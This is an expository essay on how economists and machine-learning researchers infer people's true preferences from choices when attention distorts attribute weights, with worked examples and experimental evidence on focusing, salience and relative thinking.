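# Identifying human utility functions from choices distorted by attention

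## Utility, choice data and what it means to identify a preference

Researchers often have to infer what people value from little more than their choices. Economists estimate what a shorter commute is worth to travellers from the routes they take. Machine-learning researchers infer a driver's goals from recorded driving so that a machine can pursue the same goals. Both usually start by assuming that a person who picks one thing over another values it more. But attention can distort choices. A buyer who keeps looking at the price tag may give price more weight than it has in the buyer's own values. Identifying a utility function from such choices means recovering the undistorted values without observing either the values or the attention.

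### From choices to utility

Economists call the practice of inferring preferences from choices "revealed preference". It goes back to Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without any reference to mental states. Preferring tea to coffee would then mean choosing tea when both are on offer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the proposal was highly influential at the time, but economists have largely not followed it. Most now seem to treat a preference as a ranking in the person's mind, for which choices are evidence. On Samuelson's definition, nobody can choose against their own preferences, so attention cannot distort choices in this sense. Such distortion is possible only if preferences are separate from choices, and then inferring preferences from choices requires an argument.

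A utility function puts numbers on a preference ranking, with higher numbers for better options. Options usually differ on several dimensions at once. Call each dimension that matters to the chooser an attribute (machine-learning researchers say "feature"), and call the set of options on one occasion a menu. The simplest utility function is then a weighted sum:

V = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … 

Here x_k is the amount of attribute k the option has, and θ_k is the true weight, meaning how much one unit of that attribute counts for the person.

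Take someone choosing between two flats. Flat A saves 3 units of rent and has no quiet to speak of. Flat B saves nothing and offers 4 units of quiet. The person's true weights on rent and quiet are 1 and 1, so A is worth 3 to them, B is worth 4, and B is the better flat. (The additive form is itself an assumption. It rules out, for instance, a person who cares about quiet only once the rent is affordable.)

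### Choice with noise

People do not always choose the option with the highest modelled value, and two people in the same observed situation often choose differently. The usual way to allow for this is the logit model. As Train (2003), in *Logit*, sets it out, the researcher splits the utility of each option into a part V, which the model describes, and a part that the researcher treats as random. If the random parts follow a particular bell-like curve, the extreme value or Gumbel distribution, independently for each option, the probability of choosing option i is

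P(i) = exp(μV_i) / Σ_j exp(μV_j),

where the sum runs over every option in the menu. Machine-learning researchers know the same formula as the softmax or Boltzmann rule. The number μ, the scale parameter, governs how sharply choice responds to value. Bierlaire, in *Note on the scale parameter*, works out the extremes: at μ = 0 every option is equally likely, and as μ grows without limit the person always takes the best one.

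With two options, only the difference in value matters, and the formula reduces to P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−μ(V_A − V_B))). If μ is 1 and flat A is worth one unit less than flat B, the person picks A with probability 0.27 and B with probability 0.73.

The formula does not settle whether those choices of A are mistakes. Economists normally read the random part as something the chooser knows about and the researcher does not, such as a friend living round the corner from flat A. Many machine-learning models instead give the agent a built-in preference for varying its behaviour. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that the two accounts imply exactly the same choice probabilities when their scales are matched, so no record of choices could distinguish them. This is a small example of an identification problem that attention makes much worse.

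### Identification and estimation

Suppose an observer watches this person, or many people just like them, choose between A and B. The observed share of A will differ from the true value of 0.27 by some ordinary estimation error, which shrinks with more data. The typical error is about four percentage points after 100 choices and less than half a point after 10,000.

Now give the observer unlimited data, so that the probability is known exactly. In the logit model with μ = 1, the logarithm of the odds of A against B equals the difference in value, which yields one equation:

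3θ_rent − 4θ_quiet = −1.

Weights of 1 and 1 satisfy it, as do weights of 3 and 2.5 or 0 and 0.25. More choices between the same two flats, however many, would not help to decide among these weights.

Econometricians call this a failure of identification. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) defines a quantity as identified if only one value of it is consistent with the model's assumptions and everything we could learn from unlimited data of a given kind. Identification comes before estimation, because if two values imply the same distribution of data, no estimator can reliably converge to the true one.

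Identification always depends on the kind of data and the assumptions, so changing either can restore it. If the observer also sees choices between a flat C, which saves 2 units of rent, and a flat D, which offers 1 unit of quiet, this adds the equation 2θ_rent − θ_quiet = 1. The only weights that satisfy both equations are θ_rent = 1 and θ_quiet = 1.

Even this answer depends on setting μ to 1. As Bierlaire points out, choice data determine only the products of μ and the weights. A person with weights of 2 and 2 who responds half as sharply to value would choose in exactly the same way. The data still determine the ratio of the weights, which is enough for most purposes because it gives the rate at which the person would trade rent for quiet.

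An unknown is partially identified when data and assumptions narrow it to a set of values but not to a single one. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) reviews thirty years of methods for describing and estimating such sets. In the earlier example with a single menu of flats A and B, stronger assumptions narrow the set even though the data stay the same. If the observer assumes only that the weight on rent lies between 0 and 1, the weight on quiet must lie between 0.25 and 1. If the weight on rent is assumed to be at least 0.5, the range for quiet shrinks to between 0.625 and 1. If it is assumed to be exactly 1, the weight on quiet must also be exactly 1.

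Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that identification problems are often a bigger obstacle than small samples, and that researchers hide them because audiences reward definite answers. Manski calls this temptation "the lure of incredible certitude". The warning applies fairly strongly to attention. A study can report a weight for quiet with a tiny margin of error when that precision comes from an assumption about attention that nobody has checked.

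### Inferring rewards from behaviour over time

Choosing a flat is a single act, but a lot of behaviour comes in sequences, in which each step changes what the person can do next. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, is the attempt to infer what an agent wants from such behaviour. A state is a situation the agent can be in, and an action is something the agent can do there. Transition probabilities describe how likely each state is to follow. States, actions and transitions together make up the environment. The reward is a number for each state, or for each action in each state, that measures how good it is for the agent at that moment. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Ordinary reinforcement learning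 starts from a reward and looks for a good policy, whereas IRL starts from observed behaviour and looks for the reward that explains it.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists had been working on nearly the same problem under another name. The choice formula is still logit, but an action's value now includes the discounted value of what is likely to follow. The choice between the two flats is the special case with one state and no future. The largest published application they know of comes from Google Maps, where researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

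Ng and Russell recognized from the start that the reward is ambiguous even when the agent is perfectly rational and the observer knows its whole policy. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) restates their theorem that a policy is optimal for a reward exactly when the reward satisfies a set of linear inequalities. Each inequality requires the agent's action in a given state to do at least as well as one alternative. Typically, a whole region of rewards satisfies them all. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because it makes every policy equally good.

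Amin and Singh sort the ambiguity by its causes. Some of it comes only from the choice of units. Adding a constant to every reward changes the total from every course of action by the same amount, and multiplying every reward by a positive number scales all the totals equally, so the best course of action stays the best. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and both sets produce the same behaviour in every possible environment. The choice between them matters only if someone wants to compare the strength of different people's wishes.

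The other ambiguity is more serious. An agent in a walled grid might always take a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a second square, y, carries a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever it lies on a shortest path to x. These different goals lead to the same behaviour in this maze.

The observer can address this by moving the maze's walls. In a new maze the agent may go out of its way to reach y, which shows that y is worth something. In another, where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent may settle for y, which gives the observer some information about their relative worth. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter free to design any environment can recover the whole reward, up to units, to any desired precision. The experimenter first compares states in pairs to find the best and the worst. The agent then chooses between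 having each remaining state for certain and taking a gamble between the best and the worst, and the experimenter adjusts the odds by repeated halving until the agent is about to switch. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision.

Amin and Singh concede that nobody has that much control over a real environment. They also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid with rewards of up to 10. With any single maze, their best estimate of the rewards was still off by more than 5 on at least one square.

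Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, reach a similar conclusion for agents that choose with logit noise. Noisy behaviour is more informative than noiseless behaviour because the probabilities show how much better one action is than another, but it still does not identify the reward. With n states and k actions, there are n × k unknown rewards. The probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n unknowns. An agent may favour an action for its immediate reward or for the states it leads to, and behaviour in one environment cannot distinguish these reasons. Cao and colleagues prove that the policies of two agents with the same reward are usually enough to distinguish them if the agents have different discount factors or face sufficiently different transition probabilities.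 The reward is then identified up to an added constant. Its scale is identified only because the proof assumes that the noise level is known, just as the flats example assumed that μ was 1.

How much this matters depends on how the reward will be used. Any reward that fits is enough to imitate the agent in the same environment. But Rawat and Rust stress that rewards that fit equally well there can predict different behaviour once the transition probabilities change, and people want predictions when circumstances change.

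Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the two-environment result into a condition that can be checked by computing the rank of a matrix. They also prove that if part of the state changes entirely on its own, as the weather does, no number of observed agents is enough to identify an unrestricted reward. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few known features makes it easier to identify, which is one reason that form is so common.

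### When attention changes a weight

These results all assume that the agent acts on its own reward, either perfectly or with noise of a known form. Without that assumption, how the agent falls short of maximizing its reward is another unknown.

In the example of the two flats, the rent is printed in bold at the top of each listing, and the person views both flats on a Sunday morning, when there is little traffic to notice. Theories differ on what draws attention and why, but we assume here that the effect is to halve the weight on quiet at the moment of choice. The attention weight a_k is the factor by which attention scales attribute k up or down. The decision weight, which governs the choice, is then w_k = a_k × θ_k. This is 1 × 1 = 1 for rent and ½ × 1 = ½ for quiet.

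Flat A still scores 3, while flat B now scores 4 × ½ = 2. The person picks A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, up from 0.27 without the distortion. But B is still the better flat for them, by 4 to 3, because the traffic will be there every weekday whether or not they thought about it at the viewing.

Halving both weights would have been almost harmless, because it is a change of units that an observer could attribute to noisier choice. Halving only one changes their ratio, which choice data are supposed to reveal. If attention halves the weight on quiet in every menu, an observer who fits a logit model to many choices will estimate weights of 1 on rent and ½ on quiet, and the model will fit well. A neighbour who pays full attention to both attributes, but cares half as much about quiet as about rent, would make the same choices with the same probabilities. Flat A is the right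 choice for the neighbour. An observer who sees only these choices cannot tell that the first person underweighted quiet.

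## How attention changes the weight an attribute gets

In the example of the flats, we assumed that inattention halved the weight on quiet. Economists have proposed several rules for calculating attention weights from the menu of options, which an observer can see. If one of these rules were right, the observer could divide the attention weights out of the decision weights. Two of the best-known rules are opposites.

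### Focusing

Kőszegi and Szeidl, in *A Model of Focusing in Economic Choice*, assume that people attend more to an attribute when their options differ more on it. Write u_k(c) for the utility that option c provides on attribute k, which is θ_k x_k in the additive model. The range of attribute k in a menu is the gap between the best and the worst option on that attribute:

Δ_k = max u_k − min u_k.

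The person then chooses the option with the highest value of

Σ_k g(Δ_k) u_k(c),

where g is a function that rises with the range. The number g(Δ_k) is the attention weight. The same sum without g is the consumption utility, which Kőszegi and Szeidl take as the measure of welfare. Their reason is that focus distorts judgement only around the moment of choice. Someone deciding between California and the Midwest may dwell on the weather, but a person who has moved to California rarely thinks about the weather in the Midwest.

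Their main example is a laptop. The buyer can pay $899 now or make 24 monthly payments of $39, which come to $936. Assume that each payment hurts when the buyer makes it, that a dollar hurts equally at every date, and that the buyer treats each date as a separate attribute. Paying now is then better by $37. But the range on today's attribute is 899, because one option costs $899 today and the other costs nothing, while the range on each later date is only 39. The buyer takes the dearer monthly plan if

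g(899) × 899 > g(39) × 936.

This holds once a dollar paid today gets just over 4.1 percent more weight than a dollar paid in a later month. With 5 percent more weight, the $899 counts like $944, and the plan looks cheaper. Today's range is 23 times as wide as any later month's, so even a weight that rises very slowly with the range would be enough to change the choice.

Kőszegi and Szeidl call this a bias toward concentration. People are too ready to choose an option with one large advantage over an option with many small ones. For example, suppose a taxpayer can evade $80 of tax, costing each of 1,000 other people 10 cents. A taxpayer who cares about those people as much as about themselves should count a $100 loss against the $80 gain. They will still evade if they give the $80 more than 1.25 times the weight they give the 10-cent losses.

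The bias disappears when both sides of a choice are equally concentrated. If the buyer can pay $899 now or $936 in a single payment next month, the larger amount also has the wider range, so the attention weights only exaggerate a difference that was already there, and the buyer correctly pays now. Kőszegi and Szeidl use balanced choices like this one to elicit consumption utility. The choice between the two flats is also balanced. The range is 3 on rent and 4 on quiet, so focusing makes flat B, the better one, look even better. The model therefore cannot explain why somebody would pick flat A from that menu. Bold type at the top of the listing might explain it, but the formula includes nothing outside the menu.

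### Salience

Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013), in *Salience and Consumer Choice*, start from how far an option stands from the menu average. Their consumer values a good at q − p, its quality in dollars minus its price. If an attribute has the value x for this good and the average x̄ across the menu, one possible measure of its salience is

σ = |x − x̄| / (x + x̄).

The numerator grows as the good stands out more. The denominator makes a given gap less noticeable when all the values are high, a property that Bordalo and colleagues call diminishing sensitivity. The more salient of the good's quality and price gets the weight 2/(1 + δ), and the other gets 2δ/(1 + δ). δ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower δ means a stronger distortion. At δ = ½, the two weights are 4/3 and 2/3.

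A shop sells an Australian wine of quality 20 for $10 and a French wine of quality 30 for $20. Both are worth $10 more than they cost. The average quality is 25 and the average price is $15. The French wine is 5 above average on both, but 5 is larger relative to the prices (σ = 5/35, or 0.14) than to the qualities (5/55, or 0.09), so its price is salient. The Australian wine's price is salient too. At δ = ½, the shopper values the French wine, net of its price, at ⅔ × 30 − 4/3 × 20 = −6.7 and the Australian wine at 0, and so buys the Australian.

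A restaurant sells the same wines for $40 more. The price gap is still $10, but it looks small against an average price of $55, and quality becomes salient for both bottles. The French wine scores 0 and the Australian −6.7, so the same person orders the French. (Both wines have equally poor consumption utility at those prices; the example assumes the diner will order one of them.) The price range is $10 in both places, so a model based only on the ranges across the two bottles predicts no switch.

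A third bottle can also cause the switch. Suppose the shop adds a wine of quality 30 for $30, and this wine is plainly worse than the French one. The average price rises to $20, the same as the French wine's price, so the French wine's quality now stands out instead of its price. The Australian wine's low price still stands out. The shopper now buys the French wine.

In the focusing model, each attribute has one attention weight per menu. Here, price gets a weight of 2/3 for one bottle and 4/3 for another on the same shelf, so an observer has no single decision weight on price to estimate.

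Bordalo and colleagues also object to focusing because it leaves out diminishing sensitivity. They cite an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a buyer would rather pay $17,500 for a car with a radio than $17,000 for one without. But after agreeing to buy the car for $17,000, the buyer would not pay $500 for the radio. The $500 seems smaller next to the price of the car, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that gives large amounts extra weight.

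### Relative thinking

*A Model of Relative Thinking* (Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2019) keeps the formula of the focusing model but reverses its main assumption, so the weight w(Δ_k) falls as the range grows. A $5,000 difference in salary looks large when the jobs on offer pay between $108,000 and $113,000, and small when they pay between $68,000 and $153,000.

They limit the effect by requiring the product w(Δ) × Δ to rise with Δ, so that a gain across the whole range still counts for more when the range is wider. Without this condition, a person choosing between one apple and one orange could choose the fruit they liked less. The condition also means that relative thinking, like focusing, still leads to the correct choice between flats A and B.

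With more attributes, the two models predict different choices. Suppose one option is better by 2 on one attribute and by 3 on another, while the other option is better by 5 on a third, so the two are equally good. The relative thinker prefers the option with two smaller advantages, because 2w(2) + 3w(3) is greater than 5w(5). A focuser prefers the option with the single large advantage.

In the laptop example, the relative thinker correctly pays the $899 upfront. But the same weighting could lead this buyer to pay $960 now to avoid 24 payments totaling $936. That happens if a dollar today gets less than 97.5 percent of the weight of a dollar in a later month.

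### The same added option, opposite effects

Bushong and colleagues illustrate the conflict with three jobs. Job X pays $100,000 with 199 days off, job Y pays $110,000 with 189, and job Z pays $120,000 with 119. The person choosing values a day off at $1,000, so X and Y are equally good and Z is much worse.

When the menu has only X and Y, both ranges equal 10 (in thousands of dollars), and the person is indifferent under either model. Adding Z widens the salary range to 20 and the days-off range to 80. Suppose the attention weight is Δ^γ. Then a positive γ gives focusing, a negative γ gives relative thinking, and γ = 0 gives no distortion.

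With γ = −0.34, salary gets 1.6 times the attention weight of days off, and the person prefers Y, which has the higher salary. With γ = +0.34, days off get 1.6 times the attention weight of salary, and the person prefers X. X and Y are the same in both cases, and the person chooses Z in neither.

Marketing researchers have long known that adding an inferior option can raise demand for the option it most resembles. Bushong and colleagues count this decoy effect as evidence for relative thinking. Other theories attribute such effects to what people infer from the menu or to regret they anticipate.

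### What the experiments found

*Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice* (Somerville, 2022) tested the two range models against each other with real purchases. Each of 150 people made 18 choices. In each one, they could buy a better version of a product, such as ten cinema tickets, a worse version, such as five, or neither. About one in five participants won $80 and had to go through with a purchase decision. Somerville also asked people what each version was worth to them, both before and after the choices.

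Some of the prices made the better version such a bad deal that hardly anyone should want it. Suppose a shopper values the better of two backpacks at $40 and the plain one at $20. If the better backpack costs $40, quality and price have equal ranges, and the shopper will pay up to $20 for the plain one. Raising the price of the better backpack to $80 doubles the range of prices. A shopper with undistorted weights would still pay up to $20 for the plain one. With γ = −0.34, price gets 0.79 times the weight of quality, and the shopper will pay up to about $25. With γ = +0.34, the shopper will pay only up to about $16.

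The results favoured relative thinking. Price increases that widened the price range led to more purchases, and adding a seemingly irrelevant option to the menu raised the average participant's willingness to pay by around 17 percent. Somerville estimated γ at −0.34, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.42 to −0.26. Using other measures of what the products were worth to people gave estimates of γ between −0.31 and −0.47, and increases in willingness to pay of 11 to 36 percent.

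A high price might instead have persuaded people that a product was good. When Somerville allowed for this, γ moved only from −0.31 to −0.24. People also differed a lot. About three quarters of the individual estimates were negative, though these estimates are noisy because each is based on 18 choices.

That exponent cannot hold for every kind of choice. In the laptop example, which has 25 dates, it implies that the buyer would rather pay $4,800 today than make 24 payments of $39. Either the weights flatten out when ranges are wide, or people handle choices with many attributes differently from choices with two.

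Payments over time have produced the opposite result. Andersson, Ingebretsen Carlson and Wengström (2016), in *Differences Attract*, recruited 602 people online and analysed the choices of 500. Participants chose between streams of small payments due today, in one week and in two weeks. The experimenters first made one stream gradually more generous until the participant switched to it, to find two streams the person liked about equally. They then added a third stream that widened the range of payments on one date, and checked whether the participant reversed the earlier choice.

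Reversals were about five percentage points more common than in control tasks, where the third stream did not change the relevant ranges. Widening the range of today's payments raised reversals by 6.2 points, while widening the range of next week's payments raised them by a statistically insignificant 2.9 points. The effect is modest and the data are noisy, since people reversed their choices in roughly a third to a half of the control tasks, as one would expect when they were so close to indifferent. Still, the effect is in the direction that focusing predicts. When the experimenters designed the third stream so that the decoy effect and focusing pulled in opposite directions, focusing outweighed the decoy effect for today's payments, but neither outweighed the other for next week's.

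In *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment by Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues in which people agreed to too much overtime when the work was spread over many days and the bonus came all at once. This bias toward concentration raised their willingness to work by 22.4 percent beyond what standard discounting could explain.

Bondi and colleagues then tested a suggestion by Bushong and colleagues that might reconcile the two sides. In simple choices, people might judge each difference against the attribute's range, which is relative thinking, or "normalization". In complex choices, they might have to pick a few attributes to look at and would pick those with the widest ranges, which is focusing, or "contrast".

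In the experiment, 1,603 participants ranked four work contracts. In the simple version, each contract paid a sum of money for counting symbols in a number of images. Two contracts stayed fixed, one offering £2.20 for 9 images and the other £2.70 for 12. The other two, one clearly the best and one clearly the worst, widened either the range of pay (from £0.10 to £4.80) or the range of work (from 1 image to 20). In the complex version, every contract also included two other chores, translating numbers into letters and waiting for a button to appear. One participant in ten had to carry out a contract.

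Focusing predicts that more people will prefer the lighter of the two fixed contracts when the range of work is wide, while relative thinking predicts that fewer will. Bondi and colleagues later repeated the simple version with new participants and a 50-pence bonus for answering within 30 seconds.

| Version | Prefer lighter contract, wide range of work | Prefer lighter contract, wide range of pay | Difference in points |
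|---|---|---|---|
| Two attributes | 48.1% | 47.3% | 0.9 |
| Four attributes | 43.4% | 30.5% | 12.9 |
| Two attributes, time pressure | 59.1% | 49.6% | 9.5 |

Contrast appeared in complex choices and in simple choices that people made in a hurry. Normalization did not appear in simple choices, where the difference of 0.9 points was indistinguishable from zero and slightly opposite to what normalization predicts. This experiment therefore supports only half of the reconciling idea. The other half depends on Somerville's shoppers, who weighed only quality against price, and on the experiments of Bushong and colleagues.

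One of those experiments used nearly the same contracts as the simple version and found a relative-thinking effect of 10.8 points. The discrepancy is still unexplained, though Bondi and colleagues consider several possible reasons. The earlier participants came from a different online platform, faced larger workloads and answered in a median of 19 seconds instead of 35. Haste is an unlikely explanation because time pressure pushed people toward focusing.

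Time pressure may help explain the results of Andersson and colleagues' payment experiment, in which participants had only 20 seconds for each choice. Bondi and colleagues report that, in the published version of that study, the focusing effect shrank both when participants had to wait before answering and when they saw the payments as numbers instead of graphs.

Both forces may operate in the same person. Bushong and colleagues suggest that focusing governs how much attention an attribute gets, while relative thinking governs how large a difference looks to someone who is attending to it. Bondi and colleagues write the total attention weight as a product, f(Δ) × r(Δ), where f rises with the range Δ and r falls. Whether the product rises or falls can depend on the number of attributes and how much pressure the person is under. This seems the most plausible reading of the evidence so far,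 but it can accommodate an effect in either direction until someone estimates f and r separately.

The range of an attribute's values may not be the right summary of the menu. Daviet and Webb (2019), in *A Test of Attribute Normalization via a Double Decoy Effect*, added a second decoy that lay inside the existing ranges. Any model that weights attributes only by their ranges predicts that such an option will leave the relative shares of the others unchanged, but the decoy reduced the relative share of the option that the first decoy favoured. *Normalization of Consumer Valuations* compares a range model with one in which each option's value depends on the size and composition of the whole menu, and the second model fits the choices from two experiments better.

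### Correcting the weights in the wrong direction

An observer who wants the true weights has to choose one of these models, and the jobs example shows how choosing the wrong one leads to error. Suppose a relative thinker with γ = −0.34 truly values a day off at $1,000. In menus with the same ranges as X, Y and Z, they will give up a day off for about $620, because the wide range of days off makes each day look small.

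Let t be the true value of a day off in thousands of dollars. The range of days off in the menu is 80 and the range of salary is 20, so the observer has to solve

t^(1+γ) × (80/20)^γ = 0.62.

The exponent on t is 1 + γ because ranges in the model are in units of utility, so the true weight also affects the range. With the correct γ of −0.34, the estimate is $1,000. An observer who ignores attention sets γ to 0 and gets $620. An observer who believes in focusing sets γ to +0.34, concludes that the wide range must have made days off look too important, and lowers their estimated value to about $500, which is further from the truth than the estimate with no correction.

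The same problem arises with the laptop buyer who takes the monthly plan. An observer who assumes undistorted weights will infer that the buyer discounts the future by more than about 4 percent a year, which is not unusual. Under focusing, the choice is weak evidence of any discounting, since a perfectly patient buyer could make it too. Under relative thinking, the observer should infer a higher discount rate, because the buyer's desire to delay payment must have overcome a pull toward paying at once.

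Even with the right model, an analyst needs the right list of attributes, which can't be read off the menu. Kőszegi and Szeidl point out that a seller could describe $39 a month as about $1.28 a day, while a friend could tell the buyer to think of the total, $936. A focuser who adopts the seller's description sees hundreds of tiny costs and finds the plan even more attractive. One who adopts the friend's compares a single cost of $936 with one of $899, which is a balanced choice, and pays now. If a focuser who has the total in mind still takes the plan, distorted attention doesn't explain the choice, and the buyer probably has a real reason to put off paying, such as being short of cash.

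## Why choices alone fix only the product of true weight and attention

An observer who does not trust any one rule for attention has to treat both the attention weights and the true weights as unknown. Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, traces this problem to a 1960 paper by Block and Marschak. They imagined a man who sometimes chooses a and sometimes b. He may have trouble perceiving how the two objects differ, or he may see the differences clearly and like the objects about equally. Block and Marschak called these causes "perceptibility" and "desirability". Even choice probabilities from every possible menu could not separate the two. They warned that this could matter when predicting what happens if one cause changes and the other does not.

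For attention weights, a few lines of algebra prove the point.

### The proof

In the logit model with attention, and with μ set to 1, the probability of choosing option i is

P(i) = exp(Σ_k a_k θ_k x_ik) / Σ_j exp(Σ_k a_k θ_k x_jk),

where x_ik is the amount of attribute k in option i. Take any positive number c, multiply θ_k by c and divide a_k by c. The product a_k θ_k becomes (a_k/c) × (cθ_k), which is the same number. Every option keeps its score, so every choice probability stays the same in every menu. The same step works for each attribute separately, with a different c each time.

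The same result holds for any rule that turns the scores into choices, not just the exponential one, and it holds even if the rule has no noise. But the proof assumes that the attention weights stay the same from menu to menu.

Sufficiently varied menus do determine the product. In the example of the flats, choices between A and B give the equation 3w_rent − 4w_quiet = 1, and choices between C and D give 2w_rent − w_quiet = 1.5. The decision weights must be 1 and ½. More choices would not help to split either number into attention and true weight. The person who viewed the flats on a quiet Sunday and the fully attentive neighbour both fit:

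| | Sunday viewer | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| True weights (rent, quiet) | 1, 1 | 1, ½ |
| Attention weights | 1, ½ | 1, 1 |
| Decision weights | 1, ½ | 1, ½ |
| Probability of A over B | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Probability of C over D | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| True values of A and B | 3 and 4 | 3 and 2 |
| Better flat | B | A |
| Probability of A over B if quiet got full attention | 0.27 | 0.73 |

An observer who starts out thinking the chooser is equally likely to be either of these two people will still think so after a million choices, because every choice has the same probability for both. Yet good advice for one is bad advice for the other. The last row shows the kind of prediction that worried Block and Marschak. If the agent moves the viewings to the weekday rush hour, the Sunday viewer will usually switch to B and the neighbour will not.

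Choice modellers have had a similar argument about the scale parameter μ, which acts like an attention weight common to every attribute. Many papers claim to have measured how much scale varies between people separately from how much tastes vary, but Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, argue that these claims are wrong. People whose choices depend mostly on things outside the model have small weights on everything in it, so differences in scale make the weights rise and fall together across people. But tastes can produce correlations too. Appliance buyers who respond strongly to rebates also tend to respond strongly to attractive loans, while some people want rebates because they dislike borrowing. If the two weights have a correlation of 0.3, the data do not show how much of it comes from scale. By the same reasoning, an observer cannot identify distracted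 people by their uniformly small weights, because people with such weights may just care less about everything the model includes.

### Same demand, different losses

The ambiguity can also change how much harm a policy is estimated to do. Patel (2025), in *Price-Based Attention and Welfare*, compares two explanations of why some people buy a good and others do not. In the first, everyone pays full attention and tastes differ. In the second, everyone has the same tastes, but each person ignores the good when its price is above a personal limit. Patel proves that, if income does not affect the choice in the first explanation, the second fits any choice data that the first fits. A price rise does more harm under the second explanation.

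Suppose demand falls steadily from 100 buyers at a price of zero to none at $100, and the price rises from $40 to $60. Twenty people stop buying. If tastes differ, these people valued the good at between $40 and $60, and they lose $10 each on average. If everyone values the good at $100 and these twenty have stopped noticing it, they lose $60 each. The forty people who keep buying lose $20 each in both cases. The total loss is $1,000 under the first explanation and $2,000 under the second.

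Sometimes the observer can work out people's losses without separating true weight from attention. Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, study people who overlook some options. They prove that if each person notices the same options before and after a price change, demand alone determines the whole distribution of losses. Any such population has a fully attentive counterpart with the same demand and the same losses. The intuition is that a price change on something a person never notices does not affect that person. If people notice fewer options as prices rise, as in Patel's model, the same calculation gives only a lower limit on the losses, which is $1,000 in the example. A cap on the share of people who notice fewer options gives an upper limit.

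This does not help with the flats, because Bhattacharya and Martin assume that people correctly value the options they notice. The Sunday viewer notices both flats but misjudges one.

### When attention falls to zero

If an attribute gets no attention, its decision weight is zero whether its true weight is large, small or negative. So a decision weight of zero fits both a person who does not care about quiet and one who cares a great deal but never thought about it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) encounter the same ambiguity with the same product when people teach a robot by demonstration.

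Even a decision weight of zero is hard to establish in practice. Researchers who study travel choices call ignoring an attribute "non-attendance". Their standard model allows two weights for each attribute, one fixed at zero and one estimated, and they interpret the share of people assigned the zero as the share who ignored the attribute. *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much* (Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues, 2013) applied this model to a survey of 368 rail and bus commuters in the UK, who each made ten choices among three trips. The model implied that 44 percent of them ignored the fare.

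Hess and colleagues then estimated the weight they had fixed at zero. About half of the commuters now had a fare weight of −0.8, which was clearly different from zero, and the rest had a weight of −11.7. When the researchers restored the zero group but let everyone else's weights vary continuously, the share ignoring the fare fell from 44 percent to zero. In a second survey, of 996 rail commuters, it fell from 39 to 16 percent. They regard even 16 percent as problematic, because the model implies that a commuter who gives the fare no weight would pay any amount for a slightly faster train.

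The standard model had apparently misclassified many small weights as zeros. But even a small estimated weight is a product of true weight and attention, so it may come from a commuter who cares about the fare but barely looked at it. Alemu, Mørkbak and colleagues, in *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in choice experiments*, needed follow-up questions to find out why people had ignored an attribute. Some people said that it did not affect them, but the researchers concluded from the answers that it was inappropriate to give every ignored attribute a weight of zero.

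### Choices in several contexts

An observer might hope to learn from how attention changes between occasions. Suppose the same person views flats on a Sunday and again during Tuesday's rush hour, each time choosing from enough menus for the observer to determine the decision weights. The weights are 1 for rent and ½ for quiet on Sunday, and 1 for both on Tuesday. If the true weights and the level of noise in the person's choices have not changed, attention to quiet must have doubled.

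The same choices fit two explanations of how attention to quiet doubled between Sunday and Tuesday. It could have risen from ½ to 1 because the person forgot about traffic on Sunday and could hear it on Tuesday. The true weight on quiet is then 1, and B is the better flat. Or it could have risen from 1 to 2 because the person judged quiet correctly on Sunday and overreacted to a passing lorry on Tuesday. The true weight is then ½, and A is better.

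The proof extends directly. Write a_kc for the attention weight on attribute k in context c. Multiplying θ_k by a positive number and dividing a_kc by it in every context leaves every decision weight as it was. The ratio of a_k1 to a_k2 does not change either, which is why the data can reveal relative changes in attention but not its level. (If choices are noisier in one context than in the other, the data reveal only how attention to one attribute changed relative to another.)

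With K attributes and C contexts, the observer can learn K × C decision weights. The unknowns are K × C attention weights and K true weights, so there are always K more unknowns than decision weights, however many contexts the observer adds. For example, two attributes in two contexts give four decision weights and six unknowns, and adding a third context gives six decision weights and eight unknowns.

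Separating true weights from attention takes K independent restrictions, or K − 1 if only the ratios of the true weights matter. The simplest source is an anchor, a context in which the observer knows the attention weights. If the person gives both attributes full attention on Tuesday, Tuesday's decision weights are the true weights, and the observer can work out Sunday's attention from them. To find only the ratio of the true weights, the observer just needs to know that the two attributes get equal attention on Tuesday, even if neither gets full attention.

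Patel describes a well-known use of an anchor by Chetty and colleagues (2009). Shoppers bought less when the price tag included sales tax than when the tax appeared only at the till. The researchers assumed that shoppers chose correctly when the tag included the tax. The drop in sales does not prove this, since the new tags could have made people overreact to the tax. But the assumption has independent support, because a dollar of tax costs a shopper as much as any other dollar of the price. A similar assumption about how people weigh quiet against rent would lack that support, because the two have no such equivalence.

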